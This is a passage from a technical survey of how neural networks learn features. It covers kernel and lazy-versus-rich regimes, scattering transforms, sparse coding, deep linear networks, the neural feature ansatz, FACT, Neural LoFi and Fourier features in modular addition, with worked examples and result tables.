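The result also depends on when measurement starts. *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics* (2025) describes earlier work in which the kernel changed quickly for the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and slowly afterwards. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel of a vision transformer on ten inputs over 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a reference kernel dropped sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero, so measuring change only from epoch 100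 would have made the network look lazy.

One can also compare the activations directly, without using gradients. The feature kernel of a layer is h(x)·h(x′)/n, where h(x) is the activation vector for input x, and it measures how similar the layer's activations are for two inputs. It is the right kernel for checking what a new linear readout could learn from the layer, because a regularised readout depends on the activations only through these inner products. Rotating the activations leaves the inner products unchanged, so training could change what every neuron in the layer responds to without changing the kernel.

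A change in the feature kernel also doesn't have to be useful. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) calculated how one gradient step changes each layer of a very wide linear network. Every layer's feature kernel gains a component aligned with the target, and the gain grows with depth, in the ratio 1 : 5 : 14 for the first three layers. But ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) on the new features gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, regression on the new features never beats a well-tuned regression on the original ones. It can help when the data vary most along a direction that also matters for the target.

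The last check is to train a readout on the untrained network and test it on new inputs. Without this baseline, a good readout from the trained network is weak evidence that training created new features. A high baseline shows that the task didn't require new features, but the network may have learned some anyway. The same concern about baselines applies to sparse autoencoders, because some of their own directions barely move from their random start.

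Even impressive abilities can come from fixed features. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied a simple version using kernel regression, whose features never change. Each prompt contains a few input–output pairs from an unknown linear function, plus one input whose output the model must predict. In one setting with 16 training functions, their theory predicts that the error on unseen functions falls close to the best achievable as the number of training prompts grows, then rises again as the model memorises the 16 functions. The theory agreed with experiments up to 50,000 prompts, the most they could test.

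Other tasks do separate the rich and lazy regimes. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trained networks to judge whether two symbols were the same. Rich networks learned the relation itself, while lazy ones relied on statistical associations and needed far more training data. The comparison is informative because the experimenters could make the same kind of network either lazy or rich. An analyst who suspects that an ability depends on learned features can retrain the network with a large output multiplier to make it lazy, then check whether the ability survives. The comparison is fair only if the lazy copy also fits its training data, as the CIFAR-10 result shows.

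### Language models

Developers pretrain a language model from random weights on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples. The two stages may well be in different regimes.

There are few direct measurements of how pretraining changes the kernel in large language models, and the best argument that it does is indirect. Yang and Hu proved that in the infinite-width kernel regime, pretraining doesn't help when a new readout is trained for a later task, because the readout depends on the feature kernel, which is the same as at random initialisation. Pretraining gives no benefit even if the whole network is retrained on the later task. Pretrained language models are very useful for later tasks, so their pretraining can't be lazy in this sense. Yang and Hu also computed the kernel and feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word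 from text. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in the feature-learning limit.

*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) provides some evidence from architecture too. It studied a simplified form of attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions. The simplified attention moved further from its kernel limit as it grew wider, whereas fully connected networks approach theirs. This result concerns a simplified component, not a pretraining run.

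Fine-tuning starts from features that are already good, so there is less need to change them. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it is nearly linear, and *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when one fine-tunes a sufficiently wide pretrained transformer. The measurements are less tidy. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with only 125 million parameters, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. They added a penalty for moving away from the starting point and compared each result with its linear approximation. These are their figures for a task that classifies text as positive or negative:

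| Penalty strength | Distance moved by the weights | Gap between outputs and linear approximation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 0 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |

A strong penalty brought the model closer to its linear approximation but somewhat reduced accuracy. Between the last two rows, the weights moved further while the gap shrank, so ranking these runs by weight movement would have put them in the wrong order. Without the penalty, the KL divergence between the predictions of the model and its linear approximation was 0.54. If that is an average per example in natural-log units, it is about as large as the divergence of a 96% confident prediction from a coin toss, so it is hard to call the model nearly linear. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that earlier work found kernel-like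 fine-tuning only under some conditions, with a meaningful prompt among the most important.

Classifying a whole model as lazy or feature-learning may also be too coarse. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests classifying individual directions of the kernel instead, based on results for two-layer linear networks. A fine-tuned model could keep nearly all its pretrained features and still learn a few new ones, which an average over the whole kernel would easily miss.

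## Predicting features from known structure in the data

Measuring kernel change can show that a network learned new features, but not which ones. Berner and colleagues present two mathematical attempts to derive the features from knowledge of the data. One starts from changes to an image that do not affect its label, such as small shifts. The other assumes that every image is a sum of a few patterns from a large set. Both concern convolutional networks, in which each layer slides the same small filters over every position of its input. This operation, called convolution, is written ∗ below.

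### Invariance and the scattering transform

A function of an image is invariant to translation if shifting the image doesn't change the function's value. The Fourier modulus is a simple example. The Fourier transform represents a signal as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a size and a phase (where its peaks fall). Shifting the signal changes only the phases, so the list of sizes, which is the Fourier modulus, stays the same.

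The Fourier modulus makes poor image features, though. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, point out that a single spike and a chirp (a wave whose frequency rises steadily) have the same flat modulus. The modulus is also very sensitive to stretching, even when the stretch is much smaller than the differences between two people's handwriting. A 1% stretch moves a component at frequency 10 by 0.1 and one at frequency 1,000 by 10. If each component occupies a band about one unit wide, the low one stays roughly where it was, while the high one no longer overlaps its old position.

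Mallat (2011), in *Group Invariant Scattering*, replaced the waves with wavelets, which are short wave packets that fade out at both ends. Each wavelet responds to a band of frequencies. The band widens in proportion to its centre frequency, so a 1% stretch moves every component by the same small fraction of a band. The scattering transform then works as follows:

1. Convolve the image x with wavelets of several sizes and orientations. The result for one wavelet, x ∗ ψ₁, shifts when the image shifts. Averaging it now would give an invariant but useless number, because the positive and negative parts of a wavelet cancel and the average is always zero.
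2. Take the modulus, |x ∗ ψ₁|. The wavelets are complex-valued, so this step removes the phase and leaves a smoother signal, the envelope, which records how strongly the wavelet responds around each position.
3. To keep track of how the envelope itself varies, treat it as a new signal and repeat the first two steps with a second wavelet, which gives ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂|. More rounds are possible.
4. Average the result of every round over a window of width 2^J, by convolving it with a smooth bump φ. The features are the averages |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ φ, ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| ∗ φ and so on, plus the average of the image itself.

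Suppose a signal is the sum of two waves with frequencies 100 and 104, both inside one wavelet's band. After averaging, the first round shows only some activity near 100. But the two waves drift in and out of step, so the envelope rises and falls at a frequency of 104 − 100 = 4, and a second wavelet tuned to 4 responds. A single wave at 100 has a constant envelope, so the second wavelet does not respond to it.

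For suitable wavelets, Mallat proved three guarantees:

- **Stability to small deformations.** If a deformation moves each point u by τ(u), the features change by at most a constant times the size of the signal times (2^(−J) max|τ| + max|∇τ|), plus a term for how unevenly the stretching varies. Here ∇τ measures local stretching.
- **Near-invariance to translation.** A pure shift involves no stretching, so only the first term remains. For a shift of 2 pixels and a window of 64, it is 2/64, or about 0.03. As the window grows, the change tends to zero.
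- **Conservation of energy.** The squares of all the features add up to the sum of squares of the original signal.

Few rounds are needed in practice. Bruna and Mallat found that with their widest window, the first round held 73% of the energy of a set of photographs, the second 22% and the third under 4%.

Energy conservation is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, since the Fourier modulus also conserves energy but does not distinguish a spike from a chirp. Berner and colleagues note that similar results hold for families of filters other than wavelets. However, the proofs of deformation stability differ strikingly between families, according to *The stability landscape in wave-packet scattering* (2026).

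Mallat designed the filters in advance, without any training. The theory therefore applies to trained networks only if we assume that training finds filters with the same properties because they help with the task. In that case, fixed wavelets should be able to replace a network's early layers with little loss in performance, and the filters learned in those layers should look like wavelets.

### Sparse codes and ReLU layers

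A dictionary D is a matrix whose columns, called atoms, are patterns of length 1. A sparse code for a signal x is a vector z with few nonzero entries such that x = Dz. Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, stack such dictionaries:

x = D₁z₁, z₁ = D₂z₂, and so on.

The atoms of D₁ are small patterns, each available at every position in the image, and the atoms of D₂ are combinations of these patterns. If D₁ contained edges, D₂ might contain corners. Each code must be locally sparse, so only a few atoms may be active near any position, although a large image can use many in total.

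Finding the codes exactly is NP-hard in general. Layered soft thresholding is a cheap approximation. It takes the inner product of the signal with every atom, subtracts a threshold b, and sets negative results to zero. For non-negative codes, this is the same as applying a ReLU:

ẑ₁ = ReLU(D₁ᵀx − b₁), ẑ₂ = ReLU(D₂ᵀẑ₁ − b₂).

These are the equations of a two-layer ReLU network with weights D₁ᵀ and D₂ᵀ and biases −b₁ and −b₂. Requiring non-negative codes does not limit what the model can represent, because a dictionary can include the negative of each atom.

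In this example, a single layer has atoms d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), and a threshold of 2. The noise in the first row is (0.1, −0.2, 0.1).

| Signal | Inner products with d₁, d₂, d₃ | Code after thresholding | True code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3d₁ + noise = (3.1, −0.2, 0.1) | 3.1, −0.2, 1.97 | (1.1, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| 3d₁ + 3d₂ = (3, 3, 0) | 3, 3, 4 | (1, 1, 2) | (3, 3, 0) |

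With one active atom, thresholding correctly identifies it as d₁ despite the noise. Its estimated coefficient is too low because the method subtracts the threshold, but refitting the signal with d₁ alone gives 3.1. With two active atoms, d₁ and d₂, the method fails even without noise. The inactive atom d₃ overlaps with both and has the strongest response, so any threshold high enough to remove it would also remove d₁ and d₂.

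The coherence μ is the largest inner product, in absolute value, between two different atoms, which is 2/3 here. When there is no noise and all active atoms have equal coefficients, Papyan and colleagues guarantee that a well-chosen threshold finds the right atoms if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 are active locally. This limit is 1.25 in the example, so the guarantee covers one atom but not two. Noise and unequal coefficients lower the limit. Errors can also build up with depth. Even for an exact solver, their bound on the squared error at least quadruples with each layer, so it is more than a million times larger after ten layers. They suspect the bound is too pessimistic because it assumes worst-case noise.

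*A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (Bowren, 2021) derives the same ReLU step by assuming that the atoms are perpendicular. This removes the overlap problem but limits the dictionary to at most as many atoms as the signal has dimensions.

The failure in the second row comes from the method, since (3, 3, 0) has only one exact code in this dictionary. A layer with weights D⁻¹ instead of Dᵀ would read it off perfectly. Training could therefore have good reason to choose weights that are not a transposed dictionary. Papyan and colleagues take the trained weights as given and work out what the network would recover if the data fitted the model. They checked the theory on signals built to satisfy its assumptions, which leaves open whether training on real images produces suitable dictionaries. (Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to a network's activations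 instead of its inputs.)

### Replacing learned features with designed ones

Bruna and Mallat used designed features, called scattering features, to classify small images of handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, standard classifiers using these features had an error rate of 0.43%, compared with 0.53% for a convolutional network that learned all its filters. With 300 training images, the error rates were 4.7% and 7.18%. Most of the variation among digits comes from small shifts and deformations, which the scattering transform handles.

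Photographs were harder to classify with scattering. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) reports that two rounds of scattering gave about the same accuracy on the Caltech photograph collections as the first two layers of a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. But *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reports that networks trained end to end on labels clearly beat even a version of scattering that also handled rotation.

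The clearest comparison is on ImageNet. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues added a single learned dictionary between the scattering transform and the classifier. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) describes a hybrid that feeds scattering features into a ten-layer ResNet, a standard type of deep image network. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true category is among the model's five highest-ranked predictions.

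| Model | What training sets | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering | Classifier only | 65.3% |
| AlexNet (2012) | Everything | 79.1% |
| Scattering + one sparse dictionary | Dictionary, a channel-reducing step and classifier | 81.0% |
| Scattering + ten-layer ResNet | Everything after the scattering transform | 88.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 88.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Everything | 94.1% |

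Designed features alone scored 14 points below AlexNet in accuracy, and adding one dictionary of 2,048 atoms raised the score above AlexNet's. Each atom combines wavelet responses at a single position, so the dictionary adds no new spatial patterns. The channel-reducing step learns some small spatial filters, but removing it lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, compared with almost 16 for removing the sparse code.

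*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) explains why the two parts complement each other. Suppose a wavelet's response averages zero for two classes of image but has a standard deviation of 1 for one class and 3 for the other. No linear classifier can separate the classes. A ReLU gives them different means, about 0.4 and 1.2 if the responses are Gaussian. Soft thresholding in a suitable dictionary then reduces the variation within each class. A network that learns how to mix channels between layers of fixed wavelets matched ResNet-18 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

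Fixed wavelets can therefore do much of the spatial filtering in a good classifier, as the invariance account suggests. The results support the sparse-coding account less well. A convergence theorem in the 2019 paper requires the number of active atoms times the coherence to be below 1/2, and for the trained dictionary this product was about 60. Twelve rounds of thresholding still came within a relative squared error of 0.02 of the best sparse code, so the condition is stricter than necessary. However, each round corrected the result of the one before, and an ordinary ReLU layer performs only one round.

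The code also left out a lot of the signal. The difference between the scattering features and their reconstruction was about half as large as the features themselves. Yet classifying from the reconstruction instead of the code lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and accuracy stayed slightly above AlexNet's. Training apparently produced a dictionary for distinguishing categories rather than the accurate model of images that Papyan and colleagues assume.

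The same experiment shows that a network may not learn a representation that its architecture allows. In the main version, the layers had to use the transposed dictionary Dᵀ as weights. When Zarka and colleagues allowed a different matrix to be learned in training, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.7%, but the network no longer computed a sparse code, even though it could still have done so with Dᵀ.

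### Filters and invariances in trained networks

An ordinary ReLU network can also come very close to computing a scattering transform, because convolutional layers can hold wavelets as filters and |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) for any real number u. The evidence that training produces such a network is mixed. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) notes that the spatial filters of standard convolutional networks are selective for frequency and orientation, as wavelets are. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), however, first-layer filters trained on CIFAR-10 responded to contrasts between colours instead of to oriented waves. Filters from ordinary gradient training scored 1.99 for resemblance to Gabor filters, which look much like the wavelets used in scattering. Random filters scored 1.73, a small difference given standard deviations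 of about 0.5. CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 × 32 pixels, and larger images may well favour wavelets more.

The resemblance is weaker in deeper layers. *Visualizing and Improving Scattering Networks* (Cotter and Kingsbury, 2017) found that the patterns later rounds of scattering respond to are quite unlike those in the second and third layers of trained networks. Even when the wavelets are fixed and training sets only how channels are mixed, the learned part may not consist of recognisable atoms. The rainbow paper found that in sufficiently wide networks of this kind, the useful information was in the correlations among the weights, not in individual neurons. Its simple Gaussian model of the weights did not hold on ImageNet at the widths people use in practice.

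Apart from border and downsampling effects, a convolutional layer's output shifts with its input whatever the weights are, so averaging over positions gives translation invariance even in an untrained network. Stability to small changes depends on the weights, but training doesn't guarantee it. The 2014 scattering paper mentions instabilities in AlexNet that scattering networks avoid, although supervised networks were more accurate.

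Which invariances are useful also depends on the task. *Phase-Aware Wavelet-Based-Scattering Encoder-Decoder for Dense Predictions* (2026) found that, in tasks that need an output for every pixel, keeping the phase that the modulus discards improved results by 1.03 decibels. If that figure is a standard signal-to-noise ratio, squared error fell by about a fifth. A penalty inspired by scattering theory that encouraged the phase to vary smoothly made results worse. Phase changes sharply at an edge, and those changes carry the edge's orientation and which side is brighter.

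## Predicting features from the training process

Wavelets and sparse codes suit certain kinds of data, but neither is derived from gradient descent. Other theorists start from the training equations and try to predict which features a network will learn, and sometimes when. Two target functions are useful for comparing their formulas: f(x) = x₁², which is easy to check by hand, and modular addition, a standard problem in this field.

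### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network has no nonlinearities, so it computes a linear map whatever its depth. Its training is still nonlinear, because the output depends on products of weights. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves the training equations for a network with one hidden layer, squared error, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance.

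In this setting, training depends on the data only through a matrix Σ, which holds the correlation of every output with every input. The singular value decomposition splits Σ into modes. Each mode pairs an input pattern with an output pattern and has a strength s. Let a be the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b the weight from there to the output pattern. For suitable starting weights the modes don't interact, and each one follows

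τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, their product q = ab follows

τ dq/dt = 2q(s − q).

A small q grows slowly at first, then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from q₀, it reaches half of s at time (τ/2s) ln(s/q₀ − 1), so stronger correlations are learned sooner.

Suppose two modes have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at q₀ = 0.001. The strong mode is half learned at 1.04τ, when the weak mode has reached 0.8% of its final value. The weak mode is half learned at 3.45τ. The hidden layer causes this gap. Without it, the equation would be τ dq/dt = s − q, and both modes would be half learned at the same time.

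The theory therefore predicts which input patterns become features and in what order. If the hidden layer has only N units, it predicts that only the N strongest features survive. It does not predict what any single neuron will respond to, because the solution allows an arbitrary rotation of the hidden layer.

Saxe and colleagues tested the equations on artificial items from a branching family tree. Linear networks with small random weights followed the predicted curves closely. A network with tanh activations followed them reasonably well, though the team warned that this probably depends on the problem. *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which deep linear networks reproduced several patterns in how children acquire concepts, such as learning broad distinctions before finer ones.

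For f(x) = x₁² with standard normal inputs, the theory predicts that the network learns nothing, because x₁² is uncorrelated with every input. Its correlation with x₁, for example, is the average of x₁³, which is zero. A linear network can't represent x₁² anyway, but a nonlinear one learns it easily.

Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon (2026), in *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs*, found that similar equations also work for some nonlinear targets. Their equations predict that a network with one hidden layer needs √2 times as many steps to learn a product of two inputs as to learn the square of one, other things being equal, and this matched experiments. But the equations treat all neurons as interchangeable, so they cannot describe how individual neurons specialise, as happens in modular addition. The predicted loss was still roughly right for some simple targets where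 neurons specialised, but less accurate where specialisation mattered more.

### The neural feature ansatz

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) records which input directions a function is most sensitive to. For a function f and n data points, it is

AGOP = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

For a direction v of length 1, the number vᵀ(AGOP)v is the average squared slope of f along v. The gradient of x₁² is (2x₁, 0, …, 0), so the outer product has 4x₁² in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The average of x₁² is 1 for standard normal inputs, which gives

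AGOP = diag(4, 0, …, 0).

Unlike Σ, this matrix picks out x₁.

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that trained layers amplify the directions to which the output is sensitive. For a layer with weights W, the Gram matrix WᵀW measures amplification, since vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution) is

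WᵀW ∝ (AGOP)^s,

where the gradients are with respect to the layer's input. The 2022 paper uses s = 1, and later work allows other powers.

The team proved the relation for some special cases. In the simplest, there is one training example x, and only the first layer is trained, starting from zero. Every gradient step adds a matrix of the form uxᵀ to W, so W always has the form vxᵀ, and WᵀW is a multiple of xxᵀ. The gradient of the network's output with respect to its input is a multiple of x, so the AGOP is also a multiple of xxᵀ.

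With more examples, the evidence is mostly experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two sides. They subtracted the initial weights first, so the match was not just left over from initialisation.

The AGOP can also reveal unintended features. One of their networks detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 90.8% accuracy, but the largest diagonal entries of its AGOP were at the eyes. Giving every test face the same lips lowered accuracy by 3.7%, whereas replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2%.

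### Learning features without a neural network

Computing the AGOP of a trained network requires the trained network, so the ansatz alone is a relation and not a forecast. Radhakrishnan and colleagues turned it into a forecast with the recursive feature machine (RFM), which needs only the data. It uses kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples:

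1. Set a matrix M to the identity, so that all input directions count equally.
2. Fit f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢK(x, xᵢ) to the training labels. A common similarity is K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖), where the squared distance is (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and γ is a constant.
3. Compute the AGOP of f on the training data and replace M with it, or with a power of it (often the square root).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

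If the first fit to x₁² were perfect, M would become diag(4, 0, …, 0), and the next round would use only x₁. Real fits are imperfect, so M usually reaches this matrix gradually.

On the 121 tabular tasks, the RFM averaged 85.4% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the same kernel without feature learning and 79.4% for neural networks. On 12 tasks with photographs of faces, the correlation between the top eigenvector of M and the top eigenvector of a network's first-layer WᵀW was above 0.99. But the RFM only reweights and mixes the original inputs, so it doesn't predict what deeper layers represent.

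### Where the ansatz holds exactly and where it fails

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved the ansatz for linear networks of any depth and found that the power depends on the number of layers L. With two layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x has the same gradient everywhere, so

AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁.

Suppose the layers are balanced, meaning W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. Substituting gives AGOP = (W₁ᵀW₁)², so W₁ᵀW₁ is the AGOP to the power 1/2. The same argument for L layers gives a power of 1/L.

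Gradient descent with very small steps keeps balanced layers balanced, just as a² − b² never changes in the equations for a single mode. If the layers start unbalanced, weight decay (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) makes the imbalance shrink exponentially, so the ansatz becomes accurate late in training.

Nonlinear networks can break the ansatz even when they fit the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues consider the target ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. A network with two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases can compute this target in only one way, apart from reordering or rescaling the neurons: one neuron reads x₁ and the other reads x₂. With unit weights, the two matrices are

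WᵀW = [1 0; 0 1] and AGOP = ¼ [2 1; 1 2],

where semicolons separate rows. The off-diagonal entries of the AGOP are positive because both inputs affect the output in the quadrant where both are positive. No positive power of this AGOP is diagonal, so the ansatz fails for every s.

This example also shows a weakness in the experimental evidence. The AGOP here equals WᵀW/4 with 1/4 added to every entry. A Pearson correlation over the entries ignores added constants, so it would give a perfect score of 1. Cosine similarity, which is 1 only for proportional matrices, is 0.89. A high score means little without the score at initialisation, because a five-layer linear network that Tansley and colleagues tested scored 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

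Adding a third hidden neuron whose input is x₁ + x₂ and whose output weight is zero makes the ansatz exactly true with s = 1. The neuron changes neither the function nor the AGOP. As with the two versions of the sum x₁ + x₂, the function alone does not determine the hidden layer. The ansatz can work only if training reliably produces some hidden layers rather than others, and weight decay would tend to remove this neuron.

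### A condition that holds at convergence

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the ansatz with a relation (abbreviated FACT) that they could prove. Suppose training minimises the average of the losses ℓᵢ plus (λ/2) times the sum of squared weights. Let hᵢ be a layer's input for example i, and gᵢ the gradient of ℓᵢ with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. When training has converged, the gradient with respect to W is zero:

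λW + (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ = 0.

Multiply from the left by Wᵀ. By the chain rule, Wᵀgᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input, ∇ₕℓᵢ. Rearranging gives

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ∇ₕℓᵢ hᵢᵀ.

The smallest example is a model f(x) = wx with target x, inputs with an average square of 1, a loss of half the squared error, and λ = 0.1. Training ends at w = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909, slightly short of a perfect fit. The left side, w², and the right side, w(1 − w)/λ, are both about 0.826. The remaining errors are small, but dividing by λ makes the right side large enough to match the left.

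FACT has no power to tune, and it holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared it with the ansatz in several experiments, including one in which each relation supplied the update rule for an RFM:

| Experiment | FACT | Ansatz |
|---|---|---|
| Match with WᵀW in ReLU networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs | Generally closer | Generally less close |
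| Match with WᵀW in deep linear networks (cosine) | At least 0.999 | Close to 1 if s = 1/L |
| Match with WᵀW on a dataset built to separate the two (cosine) | 0.994 | Below 0.068 |
| Average accuracy of an RFM on 120 tabular tasks | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy of an RFM on modular addition | 100% | 100% |

In the dataset built to separate the AGOP from WᵀW, the target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, but nearly every input is (1, 1, 0, 0). There the output is sensitive only to x₁ and x₂, so they dominate the AGOP. The network still learns x₃x₄ from the rare other inputs, and this term needs larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times as large, so x₃ and x₄ dominate WᵀW. The ansatz fails because the AGOP averages over the data, so rare inputs barely affect it even though the network needs large weights to fit them.

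Such lopsided data are unusual, and the two update rules performed almost equally well on ordinary tabular data, so we can't determine from accuracy alone which relation describes feature learning better.

FACT also explains little about how features develop. On CIFAR-10, its match with WᵀW was poor for most of training and improved sharply only near the end. Even at convergence, it doesn't determine a unique solution. For example, W = 0 always satisfies it, because multiplying by Wᵀ makes both sides zero.

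### When a feature emerges

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, study the beginning of training. They assume that all weights start very small and that the layers train one after another. Let z be a layer's input and y the label minus its average. Early in training, each step changes a neuron's weight vector w by roughly a multiple of the average of yz, plus a multiple of Cw, where

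C = (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ.

Repeatedly multiplying by C amplifies the eigenvectors with the largest absolute eigenvalues, so these become the layer's features. For the target x₁², the centred label is x₁² − 1. The top left entry of C is then the average of (x₁² − 1)x₁², which is 3 − 1 = 2, and all other entries are zero. C gives x₁ directly from the labels, whereas the RFM has to fit a predictor first.

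Neural Low-Degree Filtering (Neural LoFi) turns this into a procedure that doesn't use gradient descent. In each layer, it keeps the directions given by the average of yz and by the leading eigenvectors of C, then passes the results through a random nonlinear layer to produce the next z. After the last layer, it fits a linear readout.

The procedure also gives a criterion for when a feature emerges. Let φ be a candidate feature, a linear function of z with a weight vector of length 1. Its relevance is the size of the average of yφ² over the whole distribution. A finite sample gives only an estimate, and with many candidates, some will look relevant by chance. A new feature emerges when the highest true relevance, ρ, is well above the largest estimation error among the remaining candidates. Up to logarithmic factors, this error is at most

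r√(D/n),

where D is the effective number of dimensions left to search and r is the typical scale of the fluctuations. The number of examples must therefore be well above r²D/ρ². With r = 1, D = 100 and ρ = 0.1, this threshold is 10,000 examples. A feature half as relevant needs four times as many.

Dandi and colleagues tested the criterion on the task of distinguishing animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. They computed eigenvectors from samples of various sizes and compared them with eigenvectors from 60,000 images. The overlap for individual eigenvectors rose sharply near the predicted sample sizes. This is good evidence for the noise estimate, but the eigenvectors came from LoFi's own procedure and were not features of a network trained by gradient descent.

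The comparison with gradient descent was less clear. When the team trained a four-layer network one layer at a time, each layer's overlap with the LoFi features grew while that layer was training. The overlap no longer grew in clear steps when they trained all layers together, as is usual. In a convolutional version, LoFi's leading first-layer filter responded to colour and several others resembled edge detectors, so label correlations alone can produce some familiar visual features.

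Because C uses only pairs of coordinates, it misses some targets entirely. If the label is the product x₁x₂x₃ of three independent inputs, each equal to +1 or −1, every entry of C averages to zero. In a scaled version of this task with 50 inputs, Boix-Adsera and colleagues found that an RFM identified the three relevant ones from 5,000 examples. But Dandi and colleagues argue that on targets with several levels of structure, an RFM can need far more data than LoFi, because a predictor that hasn't begun to fit the target has uninformative gradients.

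### Fourier features in modular addition

In modular addition, the model receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 gives 2. The usual input has one slot for each possible value of a and of b, with a 1 in the two correct slots and 0 elsewhere, so the input doesn't indicate which numbers are neighbours.

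Networks often grok this task: they fit the training pairs early but remain poor on other pairs until much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what small transformers had learned. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, gives the modulus as 113. The transformers represent a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/p, for a few whole-number frequencies k. The identity

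cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

and the matching one for sines then give the angle for a + b. Full turns make no difference to an angle, so the remainder comes for free. The logit for a candidate answer c is a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

each of which is largest when c is correct.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the closest wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right one 1. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding several frequencies widens the gap. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by removing Fourier components and measuring the effect. They also found that the mechanism grew gradually, well before performance on new pairs suddenly improved as training removed the memorised answers.

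Deep linear theory again predicts no learning, because a alone gives no information about the answer. LoFi's matrix C does better because it uses pairs of inputs. But if one computes C over all pairs for any single answer c, every frequency gets eigenvalues of the same size. The data therefore don't favour any frequency, so which frequencies a network learns has to depend on something else, such as its random initial weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives an explanation of this kind, which it calls a lottery ticket mechanism, for two-layer networks.

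### Why each neuron should use one frequency

The margin is the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit of any wrong answer, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Under suitable conditions, training a classifier with very weak weight decay maximises this margin. Morwani and colleagues used this approach to study modular addition, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites a proof that the Fourier solution maximises the margin.

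The central idea is easiest to see with squared activations. Suppose a neuron computes (u(a) + v(b))² and adds w(c) times the result to the logit of c. The terms u(a)² and v(b)² each depend on only one number, so on average they do not favour the right answer. The cross term remains, and its average contribution to the right answer is proportional to

Σ u(a)v(b)w(a + b), summed over all pairs (a, b).

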